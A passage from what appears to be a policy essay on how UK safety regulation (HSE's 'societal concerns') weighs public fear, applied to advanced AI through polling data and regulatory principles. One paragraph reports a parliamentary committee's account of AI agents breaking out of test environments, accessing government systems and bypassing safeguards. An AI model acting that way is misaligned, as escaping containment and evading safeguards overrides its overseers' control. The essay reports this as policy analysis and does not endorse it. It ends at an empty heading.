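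*Standard setters and public risk*, a paper for a government advisory council, describes how official advice can also become stricter as it passes from one organisation to another. HSE or a standards body publishes voluntary guidance. Courts then use it to help decide whether someone was negligent, and insurers take it into account. Managers who fear liability follow the most cautious advice available, and may do more than it recommends. Much of the advice comes from the workplace, where workers usually lose nothing when a hazard is removed, but removing one from a park or footpath may mean closing the place that people came to enjoy.

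One reply is that some official responses change the things people object to, while others only draw attention to the danger. Ash argues in *Energy Supply, Risk and Justice* that governments failed to win people over to nuclear power because they attributed opposition to a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of trust. For Ash, trust means expecting fair treatment. People want the risks and benefits shared fairly and someone held responsible if negligence causes harm.

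Ash's figures help to explain why trust matters so much for rare disasters. Research from 1969 suggested that people will accept a risk someone imposes on them only if it is about 1,000 times smaller than one they choose. If the chosen risk is set at HSE's limit for workers, 1 in 1,000 a year, the imposed risk could be no more than about 1 in a million a year, or one death a century among 10,000 people living near a power station. The neighbours could spend their whole lives there without finding out from experience whether the operator was meeting that standard, so it is reasonable for them to ask who inspects the plant and who would go to prison if it failed.

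Parents learn something useful from an adventure centre's licence, whereas a vague warning about phones gives people a new worry and little they can do about it. Regulators could often find out which effect a proposal would have by first testing it on a few hundred people, which would cost much less than a new set of regulations.

### Discretion without a definition

HSE has no test for when a societal concern justifies stricter rules. A company can dispute an estimate of individual risk by producing its own calculation, but it has no comparable way to dispute a finding that society is concerned. HSE could cite public concern when it wants a rule and call the concern transitory when it does not.

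Even the people running the system have found public concern hard to understand. In 1982 Bill Simpson, who chaired the Health and Safety Commission, said, "I even find it difficult to grasp sometimes what 'public concern' actually means." Almond and Esbester quote him in their history of the public's place in safety regulation.

There is evidence that such discretion favours people who are good at lobbying. Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin studied nine British systems for controlling risks, ranging from dangerous dogs to pesticide residues. According to Michael Spackman's review in Chilton and colleagues, they found that pressure from organised interests predicted the size and style of regulation better than either general public opinion or people's inability to protect themselves. Many of the regulators they interviewed thought that responding to public opinion meant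 listening to protesters and organised critics.

But dropping the term would not remove the discretion. Almond and Esbester explain that before the mid-1980s, the Commission assumed its trade union and local authority members spoke for the public. The MP John Golding asked whether this was a "conspiracy of science between workers and employers". Numbers can also hide official judgements, such as the choice of 1.4 as the power in HSE's formula for major accidents.

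Defenders of HSE can also point out that "reasonably practicable" is vague and that British safety law has depended on it for decades. But courts have had many chances to say what that phrase requires. They have had far fewer chances to clarify "societal concerns", because it is a policy term and not a test in the Act. The reply therefore works only if HSE provides some of that clarity itself, by stating in each case whose concern it is acting on, what evidence there is for that concern, and why a cheaper measure would not be enough.

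### Values, blunders and the experts' own views

The deepest disagreement is about what public fears consist of. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic argued that lay people often know less than experts about a hazard but have a richer idea of what makes it bad. They care whether the people at risk agreed to it, whether they can control it and whether someone else profits from it, none of which a count of deaths includes.

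In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein put more emphasis on how people misjudge danger. He wanted experts who are insulated from politics to make more of the decisions, using cost-benefit analysis. In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues replied that he had missed the influence of culture. People tend to form beliefs about risk that fit their picture of a good society. For example, those who admire private enterprise and established authority often think industrial pollution is less dangerous than egalitarians do, because strict regulation would imply that business leaders can't be trusted. Kahan and colleagues argue that if fears express values in this way, expert cost-benefit analysis not only corrects mistakes but also detaches the law from what ordinary people think society should be like.

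Kahan, in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (2008), extends the argument to fear itself. He compares three theories:

- On the "rational weigher" theory, people weigh up costs and benefits sensibly, and emotion is a by-product.
- On the "irrational weigher" theory, which he attributes to Sunstein, people use emotion as a quick substitute for thinking, and it leads them astray.
- On the "cultural evaluator" theory, which Kahan prefers, emotion helps people see what is at stake for the things they value.

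Kahan thinks fear and anger about a hazard can be accurate responses, just as grief is an accurate response to losing someone you love. A person who felt nothing after such a loss would have failed to grasp what had happened. He also cites research on people with damage to a part of the brain involved in emotion, who have trouble recognising threats to things they care about. He concludes that the law should sometimes give weight to these emotions, though he believes education and discussion can change them.

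Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, argue that people's outlook on society shapes experts' assessments of risk as well as the public's, and that a society committed to democracy can't simply dismiss what the public thinks. An engineer has to use judgement to decide how much weight to give a disaster that has never happened, because the data can't settle the question.

Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, answered that culture is one source of people's mistakes, because they pick up beliefs from those around them and let their moral commitments influence their view of the facts. He thinks a democratic government should respond to people's values but not to their blunders. For example, a person may be right to care about future generations but wrong about how much radiation escapes from a waste store.

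A later experiment by Kahan and colleagues bears on the dispute, and the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016) traces the experiment to this exchange. Participants read a small table of results from an invented trial of a skin cream. Suppose that 220 of 300 patients who used the cream got better, compared with 105 of 125 who did not use it. More users recovered, but the recovery rate was 73 per cent with the cream and 84 per cent without it, so the cream seems to have done harm. Fewer than half of the participants interpreted the results correctly, and those who were better with numbers did better.

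The researchers then presented the same kind of table as evidence about whether gun control reduces crime. When the figures showed that it did, liberals who were good with numbers usually found the right answer, but conservatives usually did not, however good they were with numbers. When the figures showed the opposite, the results for the two groups were reversed.

This result is a problem for Sunstein because skill at reasoning did not protect people from bias. It often helped them only when the evidence suited their views, and there is no obvious reason to think that every expert is immune. The result is also a problem for Kahan, because the participants who misread the table made an arithmetic mistake, and their values explain the mistake but do not make it correct. Sunstein has the stronger argument about facts. Kahan and Slovic are right that experts have no special authority over what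 society should value, and that facts and values are hard to separate when there is little evidence.

Kahan and colleagues themselves offer what they call the best defence of Sunstein's programme. When a government openly regulates to endorse one group's vision of society, the other groups feel insulted and the conflict gets worse. Cost-benefit analysis may avoid inflaming the conflict because it is dull.

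### Three complaints about one phone mast

Regulators need to know whether a complaint rests on a factual mistake, a value or distress, because each calls for a different response. For example, three neighbours might object when a company puts up a mobile phone mast next to a school.

A phone held to the ear usually exposes a person to more radiation than a phone mast does. Someone who believes the opposite needs accurate information from a source she trusts, such as a university that will measure the signal in her house. Tightening the legal limit would be a poor response, because it would cost money and seem to confirm her belief.

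An objector may accept that a mast is safe but be angry that the company chose the site without asking anyone. Measurements can't resolve this complaint because it is about consent, and the remedy is a better way of choosing sites. A regulator may decide against the objector after hearing other people's views, but not on the grounds that the objector has misunderstood the science.

The third person can't sleep because she is worried about the mast. Her distress is a harm even if the mast never makes anyone ill. If 2,000 residents would each pay £15 a year to be free of such worry, relieving it would be worth £30,000 a year. Spending £20,000 a year on regular public measurements would then be worthwhile if they stopped the worry, but not if they prolonged it. A government that spent money in response to every fear would also encourage people to exaggerate their fears, so it would need better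 evidence of distress than angry letters.

Objectors rarely fall into such neat groups. Someone who resents not being consulted may talk about cancer because officials have to listen to claims about health.

### Spackman's advice to HSE

Spackman, who wanted HSE to treat the parts of societal concern separately, divided them into five kinds.

| Kind of concern | Example | Response Spackman suggests |
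|---|---|---|
| Shared ethical preferences | Children deserve more protection than adults | Find out what people prefer and build it into policy |
| Institutional self-interest | A monopoly cites safety to justify investment that its customers will pay for | Consider the evidence and disregard the motive |
| Single-interest objectives | A victims' group wants to eliminate one hazard | Consider the evidence and disregard the motive |
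| Conflicting ethical world views | Environmentalists and free-market supporters disagree about GM crops | Form a view of the public good and argue for it |
| Public anger or anxiety | Parents worry about the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine | Bring the discussion back to evidence and shared aims |

The last row of the table is too simple. Spackman puts the early anger over BSE in the same category as the fear of MMR, while recognising that the anger was justified. When people are angry because officials have been complacent, the officials need to stop being complacent as well as communicate better.

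He proposed that HSE aim to reflect people's "informed and considered preferences", meaning what they would want after learning the facts and thinking them over. Neither newspaper coverage nor the replies to an open consultation can show what these preferences are. He found that researchers had conspicuously neglected shared ethical preferences, although these have the strongest claim to influence policy.

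Spackman concluded that money values can never capture everything that matters in a major public decision, and that regulators need a more systematic way of handling what cost-benefit analysis leaves out. But Spackman saw no good reason in the debate about societal concerns to reduce the role of the analysis, and concluded that with more research it could include some of those concerns, such as extra care for children or for people who have no choice about a risk.

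The second conclusion is his own judgement of the arguments, not a consensus among the writers he reviewed, since Adams and Thompson had wanted HSE to abandon cost-benefit analysis. It is still sound, because a regulator who wants to spend more in response to public concern needs to know how much more, and only some estimate of ordinary costs and benefits can provide that.

Train protection shows how the approach could work. Spackman thought it plausible that an informed public would want to spend more to prevent deaths of this kind, because they reflect on the society we live in. He doubted that people would support raising the value of preventing a fatality (VPF) by more than a factor of two or three if they knew the money could save correspondingly more lives elsewhere. Tripling the road value of £1.14 million would set a limit of £3.42 million. The Train Protection and Warning System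 (TPWS) cost at least £5 million per death prevented, so it would exceed that limit even on the most favourable estimate. However, the factor of two or three was Spackman's guess, and he called for research to check it.

Spackman was also sceptical about HSE's worry that a disaster could destroy trust. He accepted that losing trust makes regulation less effective, but saw little sign that this was a substantial problem in workplace safety. He thought it more serious in food and medicine, where the history of BSE had probably made it harder to reassure parents about MMR.

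### What official reviewers made of the criticism

The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee examined the government's policy on risk in 2006. It wanted officials to define terms such as ALARP, gross disproportion and the precautionary principle more clearly, or replace them, because it thought ambiguous terms could make people too cautious. That concern applies at least as strongly to "societal concerns", a term that is not based on a statute or line of cases.

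The Better Regulation Commission, which advised the government on cutting unnecessary rules, was worried about public pressure. In *Risk, Responsibility and Regulation* (2006), it urged ministers to separate fact from emotion and to leave risks with the people best placed to manage them. This is good advice when the public has the facts wrong, but it is less helpful when a neighbour objects to how a company chose its site, because his anger, though an emotion, may be justified.

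The government set up the Risk and Regulation Advisory Council in response to the Commission's work. One of the papers the council commissioned, *Standard setters and public risk*, takes a middle position on public concern. It describes the British approach as essentially utilitarian, meaning that it aims to get the most benefit from limited resources. The paper says public concerns moderate that approach but do not override it. HSE's framework goes further, at least in principle, because HSE is prepared to consider banning an activity that experts think is under control.

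The paper mainly criticised safety advice for neglecting the benefits of public activities. It recommended that bodies issuing such advice publish their reasoning about risks and benefits, and involve people who understand the benefits. This would also help with the public's concerns, because the public includes swimmers who want to keep a lake open as well as parents who want it fenced.

Ragnar Löfstedt, a professor of risk management, reviewed safety legislation for the government a year after Lord Young proposed abolishing the adventure licence. In *Reclaiming health and safety for all* (2011), he found no case for radically changing the law and thought many of the problems came from the way people applied it. He also wanted the government's chief scientific adviser to bring experts together to improve society's understanding of risk. His approach is partly to change public attitudes,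 whereas regulators following HSE's framework partly defer to them.

The 2025 nuclear taskforce concentrated on cost and caution. Its proposal to require only proportionate precautions would change how much a company must spend on a given risk, but what is proportionate would still depend on what counts as harm. If public distress and unfairness count, a proportionate precaution could be expensive. The government promised to define proportionality 20 years after the Lords committee asked for clearer terms, but it left HSE's framework unchanged. HSE can therefore still rely on societal concerns in every industry it regulates, without a definition that would satisfy its critics.

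## What the public fears about advanced AI

A regulator that relies on societal concerns should be able to say who is concerned, and about what. There are plenty of polls on AI, but most cover tools people already use or decisions computers already help to make. Only a few cover the fear specific to advanced AI, that systems more capable than any human could escape control. Most people in Britain say they are worried about both, but the two concerns are worth separating because someone who fears for their job may never have thought about human extinction.

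### Jobs, privacy and fraud

In October and November 2024 two research bodies, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 3,513 people across the UK. They asked respondents how beneficial they thought each of eight uses of AI would be and, separately, how concerned they were about it. The table shows six of the uses, with figures from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025).

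| Use of AI | Think it beneficial | Are concerned about it |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 91% | 39% |
| Large language models such as ChatGPT | 63% | 47% |
| Robotic care assistants | 55% | 58% |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 47% | 59% |
| Driverless cars | 45% | 75% |
| Mental health chatbots | 36% | 63% |

People's views of AI depend on what it is used for, and many consider the same use both beneficial and concerning. At least 30 per cent must have thought this of police facial recognition, because the shares who called it beneficial and who called it concerning add up to 130 per cent. None of the eight uses in the survey involves a system beyond human control, so the survey does not measure fears of catastrophe.

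More recent government surveys cover everyday worries. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) surveyed 30,698 people aged 16 and over between November 2025 and March 2026. Asked about the risks of people using AI, 74 per cent chose inaccurate information, 69 per cent privacy and security, and 63 per cent job losses. Only 3 per cent had no concerns. In June 2026, the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) found that 63 per cent of adults thought AI would increase their chances of experiencing cybercrime. Some of this worry comes from experience. In the Ada survey, 58 per cent said they had come across fraud or scams that AI might have generated, though many could not tell whether AI was responsible.

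*AI and the Future of Work* (2026), from the Policy Institute at King's College London, reports that 57 per cent of 2,000 people surveyed in April 2026 expected AI to eliminate far more jobs than it creates, and 22 per cent thought this would happen fast enough to cause civil unrest. Of the everyday worries, civil unrest comes closest to HSE's definition of societal concerns, because it would threaten society and its institutions as well as individuals. But it could happen without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

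### Dread of catastrophe

Answers to polls about AI catastrophe vary widely with the question. YouGov polled 2,344 adults on 16 and 17 January 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for controls on superintelligence. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) summarises the answers. In December 2025, YouGov polled 1,287 adults about the threat AI might pose to humanity. The table adds two older results, from the Center for Data Innovation (2024) and from YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, published in 2023 as the UK hosted an international AI Safety Summit.

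| What the poll asked | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Are you concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity? (YouGov) | December 2025 | 75% concerned, including 29% very concerned |
| Do you support prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans? (ControlAI) | January 2025 | 60% support |
| Is trying to create a superintelligence a good idea? (Center for Data Innovation) | 2024 | 21% think so |
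| What do you think of first when AI comes up? (YouGov) | 2023 | 18% risks to humanity's survival; 50% everyday life, such as jobs |

(The questions are paraphrases.)

Three-quarters of people said they were concerned when YouGov raised the possibility that AI could eventually threaten humanity, but in 2023 fewer than one in five thought of that danger first. The word "eventually" makes it easy to agree, and 45 per cent were only somewhat concerned. ControlAI's summary gives percentages without the exact questions, so it is hard to judge how much the wording encouraged support. The same poll found that 73 per cent favoured halting the rapid development of superintelligence, while 60 per cent would prohibit smarter-than-human AI. Some people may want companies to slow down without wanting a permanent ban.

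*UK Compass* separates how much people fear an outcome from how likely they think it is. Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights commissioned YouGov to survey 2,911 adults for it in December 2025. The two organisations wrote it to advise on political messages, so their interpretation needs more caution than their figures. At least a third of respondents were "extremely" concerned about nuclear risk from AI, but respondents thought nuclear dangers and AI-assisted biological weapons less likely than a loss of privacy or the replacement of low-paid workers. The Newcastle researchers had similarly found that people dreaded train accidents but thought them unlikely.

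### Distrust of companies and government

*UK Compass* found that 80 per cent of respondents distrusted the UK government's ability to control AI, and 48 per cent did not trust it at all. Yet 85 per cent wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, compared with 10 per cent who preferred voluntary industry guidelines. Most people therefore want the government to regulate AI, although they doubt that it can.

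Polls also find that many Britons distrust or dislike AI companies. Only 9 per cent of people in the ControlAI poll trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest on AI regulation, according to Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, October 2026) reported that three in five Britons were not fans of the big AI companies.

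In the Ada survey, 58 per cent said the companies that develop AI should be most responsible for its safe use, and the same share chose an independent regulator. People could reasonably distrust a company and still think it should answer for what it sells. In the same survey, 88 per cent also thought it important that the government or regulators, and not just companies, have the power to stop the use of a harmful AI product.

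People also trust some kinds of expert. DSIT found that 75 per cent trusted university scientists to give accurate information about science and technology, compared with 38 per cent for ministers and MPs. DSIT asked about science in general, so people may be warier of scientists who work on AI, particularly those at AI companies.

### Who people expect to gain

In *UK Compass*, 68 per cent believed AI would mainly benefit "the wealthiest households and corporations", and 10 per cent thought it would mainly benefit the working or middle class. A former teacher in Lancashire said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." In the King's survey, 59 per cent expected companies to spend their savings from AI on more AI, while only 15 per cent expected them to hire people for new roles.

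People on low incomes saw less net benefit in most uses of AI, even after the Ada researchers allowed for differences in age, education and digital skills. The researchers calculated net benefit by subtracting each person's concern about a use from the benefit they saw in it. Police facial recognition concerned 57 per cent of Black people and 52 per cent of Asian people, compared with 39 per cent of people overall. Both groups also worried more than average about false accusations.

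These findings are about money and the treatment of individuals. Advanced AI also raises a problem of fairness, because a company's owners would keep the profits from a powerful system while everyone else shared the risk of it going badly wrong. Someone could object to that even if their own job were safe. The belief that the wealthy will gain most from AI is related to this objection, but it doesn't show how many people share the objection.

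### Objections to building it at all

The 60 per cent who would prohibit smarter-than-human AI may not all object to it on principle. Some may think it wrong to create a mind superior to our own, while others may only doubt that anyone could control it. A pollster could separate the two groups by asking whether they would still want the ban if independent experts had shown the system to be safe.

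Some people do seem to have moral objections, though there is much less evidence of these than of distrust. YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask people in the UK what they wanted AI companies to know, and grouped their answers into 14 themes, including "human oversight and moral limits" and "safety and catastrophic risk". In the Ada survey, 37 per cent said that humans, not computers, should always make the decisions that affect people's lives and be able to explain them. Many of them probably hold this view on principle, but it concerns who should decide on a loan or a benefit claim rather than whether anyone should build a superintelligence.

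### How firm the unease is

The proportion of people who seem uneasy depends on the answers a pollster offers. In the King's survey, 41 per cent agreed that they were afraid of AI and 28 per cent disagreed, with most of the rest choosing neither. This does not contradict YouGov's 75 per cent, because being afraid is a stronger claim than being concerned. When DSIT asked people to rate AI's impact on society from 1 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), 58 per cent chose a number from 4 to 7. In Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), Australians most often chose a "balanced" approach to regulation when it was offered, but 69 per cent chose strict rules when the only alternative was minimal ones. The British question about stronger laws or voluntary guidelines also had no middle option.

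A survey tests public concern about AI better when it makes people give something up. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports an experiment run in seven countries in December 2025, with 2,029 participants in the UK. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Across the seven countries, participants chose proposals that put safety first about 56 per cent of the time and those that put innovation first about 44 per cent of the time, a difference of 12 percentage points.

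The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the United States. It was also stronger among people who thought AI's effects on society were unpredictable, a concern similar to most people's fear of unknown consequences from GM food. The 12-point gap shows a real preference, but a much weaker one than might be suggested by the 85 per cent who wanted stronger laws in *UK Compass*.

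Public concern about AI has probably grown. The share of people worried about its use in welfare decisions rose from 44 per cent in the first Ada survey, in 2022/23, to 59 per cent in the second. Concern also rose about the five other uses that both surveys covered, while the perceived benefits stayed fairly stable. The researchers warn that the two samples differed, so the comparison is only indicative.

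The government's tracker of attitudes to data and AI shows similar concern. In an earlier wave, reported by UKAuthority, 58 per cent were neutral about AI's impact on society, 25 per cent expected a negative impact and 14 per cent a positive one. *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'* (Trendall, 2024) reported that the government concluded in the fourth wave, *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), that public perceptions were "dominated by concerns". DSIT's larger 2025/26 survey is the first in a separate series, so it cannot be used to extend the trend.

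*UK Compass* claims a steadier rise in public support for AI regulation than the evidence supports. It presents its own figure of 85 per cent as continuing a rise from 62 per cent in the first Ada survey to 72 per cent in the second. The two Ada figures do suggest a trend in the share of people who said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. But the 85 per cent is the share who chose stronger laws over voluntary guidelines, so it can't be used to extend that trend.

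Explaining AI to people may not reassure them. In *UK Compass*, 63 per cent of graduates were concerned about AI's future, not far below the 72 per cent of other people. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI were more in favour of regulating it, but Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, cite research in which people with more knowledge tended to underestimate the risks. The kind of knowledge may matter. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 Americans, who were widely aware of failures they could see, such as a chatbot inventing facts, but often missed failures that start with the developer, such as problems in how a company collects and uses data. Many of the decisions that would make advanced AI safe or dangerous are similarly hidden from the public.

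Concern about AI also competes with concern about problems people face every day. When the ONS asked about the important issues facing the UK in June 2026, 88 per cent named the cost of living, 78 per cent the NHS and 70 per cent the economy. AI was not among the top three. People may think an issue is serious without putting it first, but a government cannot infer from high concern that voters would give up much else to deal with it.

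The main groups differ more in how strongly they hold their views on AI than in what those views are, although averages can hide a conflict, as Adams and Thompson warned HSE. In *UK Compass*, concern ranged from 58 per cent among people aged 35 to 44 to 78 per cent among those aged 55 and over. Men were almost twice as likely as women to be excited about AI (25 per cent compared with 13 per cent). People from ethnic minorities were more excited than White British people and trusted the government more to manage AI, yet 79 per cent of them wanted strong regulation. NatCen, the research centre that supplied the panel for the Ada survey, reports that about seven in ten people would be more comfortable with AI if it were governed by laws and regulations, a view widely shared on both left and right.

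Most of these answers took people a few seconds. The five focus groups behind *UK Compass* gave participants more time, and people in every group raised the question of who would gain from AI. Focus groups reveal people's reasons, but their members do not normally study evidence or question experts before giving a final view. In the GM debate, the small groups who did their own research for two weeks became more convinced of some benefits and more worried about the risks. Opinion on advanced AI could change in the same mixed way. Ordinary people can handle the trade-offs. When Kieslich and colleagues gave 488 Germans scenarios in which AI offered legal advice or settled disputes, the participants identified a broad range of risks and benefits and weighed them against each other.

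### Using AI while distrusting it

Many people who worry about AI also use it. DSIT found that 59 per cent of adults had used generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, in the previous three months. Three-quarters of those users, or about 44 per cent of all adults, used it at least weekly. That share is close to the half reported in YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*.

People who use AI every week are arguably not very worried about the tools themselves, and their behaviour may be a better guide to this than their answers to pollsters. People who thought a chatbot seriously dangerous to them would probably stop using it, and 65 per cent of users told DSIT that they used AI to save time.

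People's use of AI is weak evidence that they accept the risks of advanced AI. An office worker who uses a chatbot to draft an email does not accept the risks of a system that nobody can control, any more than someone who switches on a light approves of nuclear power. People do not always choose freely to use AI either, since 54 per cent of generative AI users in DSIT's online sample used it for work. In the King's survey, 43 per cent expected to use AI in future, while 48 per cent said they would rather avoid it. The Tony Blair Institute, which wants faster adoption of AI, found that even people with good experiences of AI remained concerned about its effects on society.

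### AI and the three conditions in HSE's scoring model

In the model AEA built for HSE, a hazard becomes a societal concern only if people cannot make an informed choice about the risk, enough of them feel at risk, and the risk has some worrying quality. Polls about AI give the group that does the scoring evidence on some of these conditions, but it would have to guess about the others, and polls cannot replace its judgement.

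People have some informed choice about the AI tools they use themselves. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42 per cent deliberately limit their use, largely for privacy and security reasons. People have less choice when an organisation uses AI on them. Only 18 per cent of respondents to the Ada survey had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits, and claimants who do not know about such a system can hardly choose to avoid it.

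Individuals have almost no choice about the risks of advanced AI, since nobody can opt out of a catastrophe. They may not be well informed either. In the 2024 survey by the Center for Data Innovation, 40 per cent had not known that leading AI companies were trying to create superintelligence. In the Ada survey, half felt that decisions about AI did not represent their views and values, and 27 per cent felt that they did. The case that advanced AI meets this condition is strong, although it rests more on the nature of the danger than on the survey results.

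It is harder to decide whether enough people feel at risk. A group would probably give a high score if it relied on YouGov's 75 per cent, but would give a lower one if it relied on the 18 per cent who thought first of humanity's survival, or on the *UK Compass* finding that the worst outcomes seem less likely. The group would also have to decide which hazard it was scoring. Worries about jobs, privacy and fraud would easily meet the condition for the AI now in use, but counting them as evidence of concern about superintelligence would inflate the score.

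AI meets the third condition most clearly, because any one of dread, inequity or distrust is enough to meet it, and the polls contain good evidence of the last two. The model also separates trust in experts' knowledge of a risk from trust in those who manage it. People have little faith in companies or the government to manage AI, but most trust university scientists on science in general. If that trust extends to AI, an independent scientific assessment could persuade people where a company's assurance would not, though it would not change their view of who stands to gain from AI.

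## Whether unease about advanced AI should count as a reason to regulate

In the British cases, the question was whether public concern could justify more control than a low risk figure did. When Parliament debated adventure centres, for example, an MP could list the children who had died, and even rough figures for visits showed that the risk was small. Advanced AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, and there is no agreed figure for the risk because experts disagree about whether one is likely or barely possible.

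Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of AI killing everyone in Britain at 1 in 1,000, and another puts it at 1 in 10 million. The first risk is ten times HSE's limit of what is tolerable for the public, and the second is a tenth of the level HSE counts as broadly acceptable. For a population of 70 million, at HSE's current value of £2,264,000 per death, removing the risk would be worth about £158 billion a year on the first estimate and £16 million on the second. A regulator could therefore justify almost any policy by choosing which expert to rely on. These sums are only a rough guide, because HSE's value is meant for small risks and leaves out people not yet born.

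### Low risks, unknown risks and objections that are not about safety

Some uses of AI have risks that are low and easy to measure. A system that steers trucks around a warehouse, for example, soon builds up an accident record. If the record is good and the workers still object, their unease does not change the measured risk, but it may be a sign that they distrust the firm that keeps the record or that nobody consulted them. An independent inspection would address the first problem and a proper consultation the second, both at little cost.

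The 2001 framework allows strict control of a risk that nobody can measure, even if the public is not uneasy about it. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to take preventive action. HSE applies this principle when two conditions hold. First, evidence or a plausible account of cause and effect gives good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote. Second, the uncertainty is too great for anyone to evaluate the possible outcomes with confidence. HSE then works from credible scenarios. For example, it can assume that a chemical suspected of causing cancer does cause it, and control the chemical accordingly.

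Advanced AI appears to meet both conditions, although HSE wrote them with other hazards in mind. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) breaking out of test environments, accessing government systems and bypassing safeguards. These incidents make it plausible that a more capable system could escape control, though they do not show how likely a catastrophe is. On HSE's reasoning, that possibility would justify precautions even if nobody in Britain were worried. Public unease matters more to the question of how much people are willing to give up for those precautions, which experts cannot answer from the evidence alone.

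Other objections would remain even if someone proved the technology safe. A person may object to superintelligence on principle, or resent a few companies deciding for everyone whether to build it. Parliament can legislate for such reasons, as it often does on moral questions, but a safety regulator that acted on them would imply a danger it had not found.

### Four uses for public unease

Public unease might be evidence that experts have missed a hazard. HSE distinguishes uncertainty, where assessors know what could go wrong but not how likely it is, from ignorance, where they have not thought of the hazard. It seeks to address ignorance by involving many disciplines and "communities of interest" and by publishing its thinking early. Kieslich and colleagues make a similar argument about AI, citing research finding that experts often ignore the experience of the people affected.

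Someone whose benefit claim a computer has wrongly refused is worth listening to because they have experienced the harm. That reason is weaker for superintelligence, which nobody has experienced. Most people know of the danger only from scientists, companies and the press, so a regulator would do better to question those sources directly. People inside the companies may know more. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that a researcher in OpenAI's safety team and an engineer at Google DeepMind had both publicly backed the American bill. The Commons committee lists poor protection for whistleblowers among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, and closing that gap would probably uncover more hazards than another opinion poll would.

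Unease might also show that people do not consent to a risk. People cannot opt out of living in a world with superintelligence the way they can opt out of canoeing, so there is a strong case for asking them first. HSE accepted the same point about nuclear power in 1988. However, people will never all agree, and whichever side wins will impose its choice on the other. A patient who hopes that advanced AI will find a cure, for example, has not consented to a ban. Giving each person a veto would therefore work badly. It makes more sense to treat consent as a demand that elected representatives, rather than companies, make the decision.

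Worry can be a harm in itself, as it was for the neighbour who lost sleep over a phone mast. If 10 million adults would each pay £10 a year to stop worrying about AI, relieving their worry would be worth £100 million a year. That could justify a good deal of independent testing, but a broad ban on AI might cost far more. Relieving worry is a benefit only when the worry is misplaced. If the danger is real, a regulator who calms people makes it harder to win support for controlling it.

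Unease can most easily justify opening an inquiry. A public belief that something is wrong can already bring an issue to HSE's attention. An inquiry can find out whether people are worried about jobs, companies or catastrophe without committing the government to a ban. One objection is that a regulator that investigates whatever worries people may neglect hazards that don't, such as radon. Another is that an inquiry can become a substitute for action, which HSE calls "paralysis by analysis". A deadline would help limit delay, and regular scientific monitoring would help identify neglected hazards. Neither objection is a good reason to refuse an inquiry, because nobody has to show that the public is right before starting one.

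### Applying HSE's limits to AI

HSE warns against regulating in response to passing fears, and attitudes to AI could well change. Lundgren and Tallberg expect them to shift as people experience the technology's effects, and compare them with attitudes to nuclear energy, which are sensitive to dramatic events. The danger of acting too soon depends on which mistakes a government can undo. Parliament can end an unnecessary pause, though it cannot recover the lost time. Nobody can reliably recall an open-weight model once its developer has published the numbers that make it work, because anyone may have a copy. Where public concern is part of the reason for a restriction, these considerations favour a temporary measure with a review date over a permanent ban.

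HSE also leaves disputes that are not mainly about safety to the political system, and much of the concern about AI and jobs would fall into that category. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said he understood people's anxiety about their jobs and their children's future. He promised never to leave working people to bear the cost of the change, which is a commitment about economic policy. If a rule restricted a model to protect jobs but was presented as a safety measure, the public would find it harder to judge both safety policy and economic policy.

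HSE's third limit is that democratic processes must establish what society thinks. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concludes that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". But elected politicians may not share the public's priorities. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than other people did. Many ministers, officials and AI researchers belong to that group, so Parliament would have good reason to seek other people's views before deciding how much risk the country will accept.

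### When the public is calm

Even if public concern can justify stricter rules, HSE does not treat a lack of concern as a reason to loosen them. People may be unconcerned about a familiar risk that is small for each of them, but HSE may still want tighter rules because so many people face it. Its example is the law that made hard hats compulsory on construction sites.

Public calm can exempt a risk from controls only if the risk is extremely low. An equally low risk that alarmed people would need those controls. Advanced AI could not qualify for this exemption even if the public were calm about it, because nobody can show that the risk is extremely low, and HSE does not accept an absence of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk.

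A critic could reply that public opinion then only ever counts in favour of more control. That is a fair criticism if opinion is treated as evidence of danger, since a regulator who learns from people's alarm should also be able to learn from their calm, though in practice neither is very informative about superintelligence. The criticism does not apply to consent, because if the lack of public consent is a reason to stop a project, gaining that consent must remove the reason. A separate objection that the system is unsafe would remain.

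### What a restriction would cost

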